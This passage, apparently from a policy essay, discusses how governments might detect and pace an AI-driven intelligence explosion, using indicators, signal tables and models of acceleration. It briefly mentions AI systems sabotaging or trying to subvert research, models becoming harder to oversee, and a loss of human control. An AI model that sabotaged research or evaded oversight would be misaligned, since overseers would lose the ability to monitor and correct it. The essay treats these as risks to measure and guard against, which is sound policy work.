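| SAFE AI Act, from enactment to most measures | 18 months | 3 years | 15 years |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and on that forecast most of the act would take effect after the year it was meant to govern. If the sceptics are right and the transition takes a decade, 18 months is a reasonable time to set up a regulator.

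Lead times only matter for laws that don't exist yet. California's law already applies and New York's will apply from January, so both would be in force throughout a final year that began in 2027. Congress could also act without new legislation by subpoenaing Anthropic, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz endorses. This could give legislators METR's unredacted report.

### The case for pacing

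Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow or limit the automation of AI research. They give three reasons.

Threats could grow faster than defences. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, because attack and defence both run on computers.

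People could also lose control of the systems. Nobody yet knows how to rely on AI to oversee AI, and recent models have been harder to oversee than earlier ones.

The third reason is that courts, legislatures, rival companies and foreign governments restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state with a modest military lead could turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. A company with secret access to a much better model could use it to persuade the officials who are supposed to supervise the company.

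Because internal use is important, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test a system before a company deploys it internally, or place inspectors inside the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks. Governments could also make continued development conditional on good monitoring, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research jobs at data centres. Because events would move too fast for normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures now and activate them as evidence comes in.

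OpenAI has proposed something similar for the industry in a post by Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and the company. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. If every company faced the same check, none would fall behind by stopping for it.

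The proposal doesn't specify the two hard parts, the first limit and how to pass the check. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss, together with other tests. Like pretraining loss, perplexity would miss any gains from reinforcement learning.

### The case against

A government with the power to slow AI research can use it to choose which company wins. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favourite. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the President does something similar by having OpenBrain's competitors sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Rules that apply to every company above a fixed level of capability would be harder to abuse than case-by-case approvals.

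Leaving deployment decisions with the companies also concentrates power. It puts a few executives, whom voters can't remove, in charge of the world's most capable systems.

A pause could also cause deaths by delaying medical cures, which Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. A three-month pause would postpone those cures by about three months. That is a small part of the gain, but it matters to people who would die in those months. The harm grows with the length of the pause, and temporary controls tend to become permanent. Still, it seems very unlikely that the harm from a three-month delay would outweigh even a modest reduction in the chance of losing control of AI altogether.

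The most practical objection to a pause is that rivals may not join it. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, but Siddiqui thought it might be difficult to reach agreement with competitors. Even an agreement among all American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of verifying international agreements before they need them, but nobody knows whether these methods will be ready by 2027.

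The objection is much weaker against rules that only require companies to report to the government. Reporting the pace of progress and the share of research that AI leads would take a few employees' time and would not make a company fall behind its competitors. Companies mainly worry that competitors could learn from the details. Anthropic redacted METR's report for this reason, but it could give the same figures to a regulator in confidence.

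Any prepared pause would still need a trigger that someone outside the company can check. Anthropic's threshold is the most relevant existing one, and METR concluded that the company had plausibly crossed it only after 11 weeks of privileged access.

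## Signs that the transition has begun

A trigger that outsiders can check must be based on a measurement, and the pace of progress alone is a poor choice. A company whose pace has doubled might be entering an intelligence explosion, or it might have found one very good training method. A test can give a false alarm, or it can fail to give a warning until it is too late to act.

### What researchers propose to record

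The fullest published list has fourteen indicators. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, group them by how a company would collect them:

- Five come from experiments: AI scores on research tasks, trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams, tests of whether staff would catch an AI told to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score.
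- Two come from surveys, which ask staff how much AI helps them and how far it shapes big decisions, such as launching a training run.
- Three come from daily work: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-made work contains and how long they take to find, and how often AI systems try to subvert research.
- Four come from a company's accounts and rules: the number of researchers and the spread in their performance, how the company divides its compute, compute as a share of research spending, and a list of what AI may do without approval.

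Four of the fourteen indicators measure only oversight, which affects whether people could still intervene but is weak evidence of speed. Only the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score tracks the pace of progress directly, and it doesn't show what caused that progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their indicators lag because they record automation that has already happened.

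Some signs could also move in the wrong direction. Automation should eventually reduce the number of researchers, but until AI can do everything, the remaining human work becomes more valuable, so a company might hire more people until then.

In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues suggested three categories of information that governments could require. The first covers the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, including how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. The second covers signs of its onset, namely the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress. The third covers oversight and incidents. They concede in a note that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure, so a government with all this data would still have to decide what counts as one.

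OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of these figures. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits.

### Nine signals

The table compares the main candidates. Its final-year column assumes an explosion driven by software, with AI doing most of the research.

| Signal | Ordinary progress | Final year | Who can see it | Delay | What could imitate it |
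|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Rises, then stalls at the hardest tasks | Approaches 100% | The company | Weeks | AI doing extra work of little value |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Improves three- to tenfold a year | Improves as much in months, then weeks | The company | Months | More compute for experiments |
| Slope of a capabilities index | Straight, with an occasional bend | Keeps getting steeper | The company; outsiders after release | Six months to a year | A new training method or an unusually large model |
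| Time-horizon doubling time | Steady at three to seven months | Shrinks to weeks | Outside testers, mostly after release | About six months | A changed set of tasks |
| Compute for experiments and for AI labour | Both grow, at similar rates | AI labour takes a fast-growing share | The company | Days or weeks | Wasteful use of AI agents |
| Gap between internal and public models | One to three months | Similar in months, far larger in capability | The company | Until release | A safety review or a chip shortage |
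| Interval between model generations | Months | Weeks, if training runs get shorter | The company; outsiders see only releases | One or two intervals | Small updates sold as new models |
| Company revenue | Grows more slowly as companies get bigger | Jumps, or stalls if research takes the chips | Investors | One or two quarters | A fast-growing company becoming more of the total |
| World output | Grows about 3% a year | Probably about the same | Everyone | A year or more | A building boom |

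Only the company can see the quickest signals. Of these, I would watch the division of compute most closely. Companies already track their chips carefully, and chips used to run AI systems for internal research can't serve customers at the same time. A company that moves a large part of its compute from customers to these systems probably believes that their research is worth the lost revenue.

The information could be wrong, and it is also commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would work poorly for detection, because if one of five equal companies doubled its pace, the industry average would rise by only 20%.

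Staff surveys are quick too, but there is no agreed way to convert the answers into a pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, ten times the fourfold uplift that its staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. The twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's October polls would therefore set off an alarm based on Redwood's conversion but not one based on Anthropic's.

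### False alarms

In a false alarm, progress speeds up once and then settles at the new pace or falls back. Something like this happened in April 2024, when the best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That acceleration was about as large as the one METR has since measured at Anthropic, but it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, not with AI taking over research. It would have set off any alarm designed to trigger when progress nearly doubled.

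Estimates of acceleration are less reliable when they rest on short records. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes two of Anthropic's estimates of how much progress sped up. If the new trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, progress became 1.86 times as fast. If it starts at the next model, Opus 4.6, progress became 4.28 times as fast, because the new trend then depends entirely on a jump of about eight points in two months. With several more months of data, METR arrived at 1.9, which is much closer to the lower estimate.

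The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe could also cause a false alarm. They expect AI to bring the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, but some of these areas have little room for improvement. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. An investigator would correctly find that AI caused the acceleration, but it would still end once the program reached that limit.

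A doubling in the pace of progress is only moderate evidence that the final year before a singularity has begun. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coming year is the final one, and that progress would visibly double in 90% of final years but also in 30% of other years. Seeing it double would raise the chance from 20% to about 43%. That justifies a close look inside the companies, but a government that announced an intelligence explosion on this evidence would more likely be wrong than right.

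### Misses

Missing the transition is more dangerous than a false alarm, and the simplest way to miss it is if the evidence stays inside one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

A company could also miss the change in its own data. Suppose AI does 95% of the research, but the pace is limited by people, who still have to choose its direction. If AI learns to do that too, the share of research done by AI rises by only five percentage points, even though the main limit on the pace has disappeared. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn about this case. A chart of automation could therefore look unremarkable in the month when the limit disappears.

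Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the start of an explosion may be invisible even to someone with good data. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R = (gain in research productivity from better AI × share of it that reaches the next system) / rate at which further progress gets harder

If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one in the next round of development, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. In his main scenarios, a round takes half a year, so with an R of 1.2, an extra gain today would grow by at most 44% in a year. That would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. With an R of 3, the gain could grow ninefold.

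Conversely, fast progress doesn't require an R above 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R never reaches 1, but human-level AI still arrives nearly three years earlier because of feedback. More staff and chips can also speed up progress without changing R. Burtsev admits that nobody has directly estimated the quantities in his formula, so his dates mean little. The distinction between a fast process and a self-amplifying one is still useful.

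In his model, an explosion can also go undetected in a way that no single company could prevent. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.8, so neither could sustain an explosion alone, but each improvement at one also adds 0.3 of an improvement at the other through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The combined R is 1.1, so progress across the pair amplifies itself. Inspectors who examined each company separately and counted only its internal loop would clear both.

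### A year of data for a twelve-month process

METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, and it published its measurement on 5 November 2026. A twelve-month explosion that began in October 2025 would have ended before the report came out.

METR could hardly have detected the acceleration much sooner with this method. If models appear at a steady rate, halving the length of the record makes the error in the slope nearly three times as large. After a year, METR's interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8. After six months, a similar calculation would have given an interval from below 1 to above 4, which includes 1, the value for no acceleration.

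In a real explosion the change would keep getting bigger, which helps, but less than one might hope. In the growth equation that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, the pace of software progress is inversely proportional to the time left. Someone who fits a single new slope from the start of the year measures roughly the average pace since then, which falls further and further behind the current one:

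| Months since the year began | Months left | Current pace (1 at the start of the year) | Average pace so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 1.85 |
| 11 | 1 | 12 | 2.7 |

After nine months, with three left, the observer would report that progress had become a little less than twice as fast, much as METR did in November. The true pace would be four times the starting pace. If checking and publishing took another two months, readers would learn about a doubling when the pace was already twelve times the starting pace. An index that also counts training compute would respond even more slowly, because compute would still be growing at its ordinary rate.

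Checking more often shortens the delay in detecting a change but causes more false alarms. If each monthly check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 46%. Measurements that don't require estimating a trend are better. METR, for example, directly compared two Claude models on the same research task in eight-hour sessions. A company could run a similar comparison within weeks of finishing a new model.

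### Holding staff and compute constant

Progress that keeps speeding up while staff and compute stay the same would best distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-off gain. This is close to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. An observer has to remove the effect of any added staff and compute before attributing the acceleration to AI.

The test is more demanding than it sounds. Ordinary progress would slow under these conditions, so even keeping up the old pace would be a striking result. Suppose that software normally triples in quality each year, that staff and compute also triple, and that doubling research effort doubles the pace. (This makes r equal to 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.) If a company froze its staff and compute and AI gave no extra help, the growth rate of its software quality would fall by about half within a year, because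 ideas would keep getting harder to find.

Now suppose that something doubles the pace overnight. On the same assumptions, the pace compared with the old one would develop as follows:

| Time since the doubling | One-off gain, inputs still tripling each year | One-off gain, inputs frozen | Self-sustaining acceleration, inputs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 0.95 | Above 2 |
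| 12 months | 1.2 | 0.6 | Above 2 |

If inputs keep growing as usual, a one-off gain still looks like a substantial acceleration after six months, and an observer could easily mistake it for a self-sustaining one. If inputs are frozen, the pace after a one-off gain has by then fallen below its old level, while in a self-sustaining acceleration it is still rising. Even a fairly crude measurement could detect this difference.

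A growth spurt could still pass the test for a while if AI keeps finding improvements in one area that hasn't reached its limit. The company would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models and check that the gains come from more than one part of the training process. Burtsev suggests a similar check of whether each increase in AI's research ability does more to produce the next increase than the previous one did. Neither check could prove that the acceleration would continue, but a speed-up that lasted three generations with the same people and chips would be hard to explain as luck.

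No leading company will freeze its staff and compute to run this test, but an analyst can approximate it by subtracting the effect of growing inputs, as Tadepalli did roughly for Anthropic's research compute. Three of the fourteen indicators would provide most of the data for a better estimate: compute efficiency, the number of researchers and the division of compute. The analyst would also need to know how much each input contributes to progress. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

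A company could also run the test on one team. It would keep the team's staff and monthly allowance of chips fixed, give the team each new model, and record how quickly the team improves the same training process. The allowance would have to cover the team's AI agents as well as its experiments, since otherwise the team could speed up just by running more agents. The team would still pick up ideas from the rest of the company, where inputs are growing, so the result would somewhat overstate AI's effect.

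Nobody publishes such a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets companies spend on running AI, and only uncertain estimates of training compute since 2024. The public contest to train a small language model on fixed hardware comes fairly close, but it doesn't limit the number of contributors or the compute they use to find improvements. METR came closest with its assessment of Anthropic, but it has done this only once, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress.

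Companies would need to start keeping such a record well before anyone suspects an explosion, because a record started after progress accelerates would not show the ordinary pace needed for comparison.
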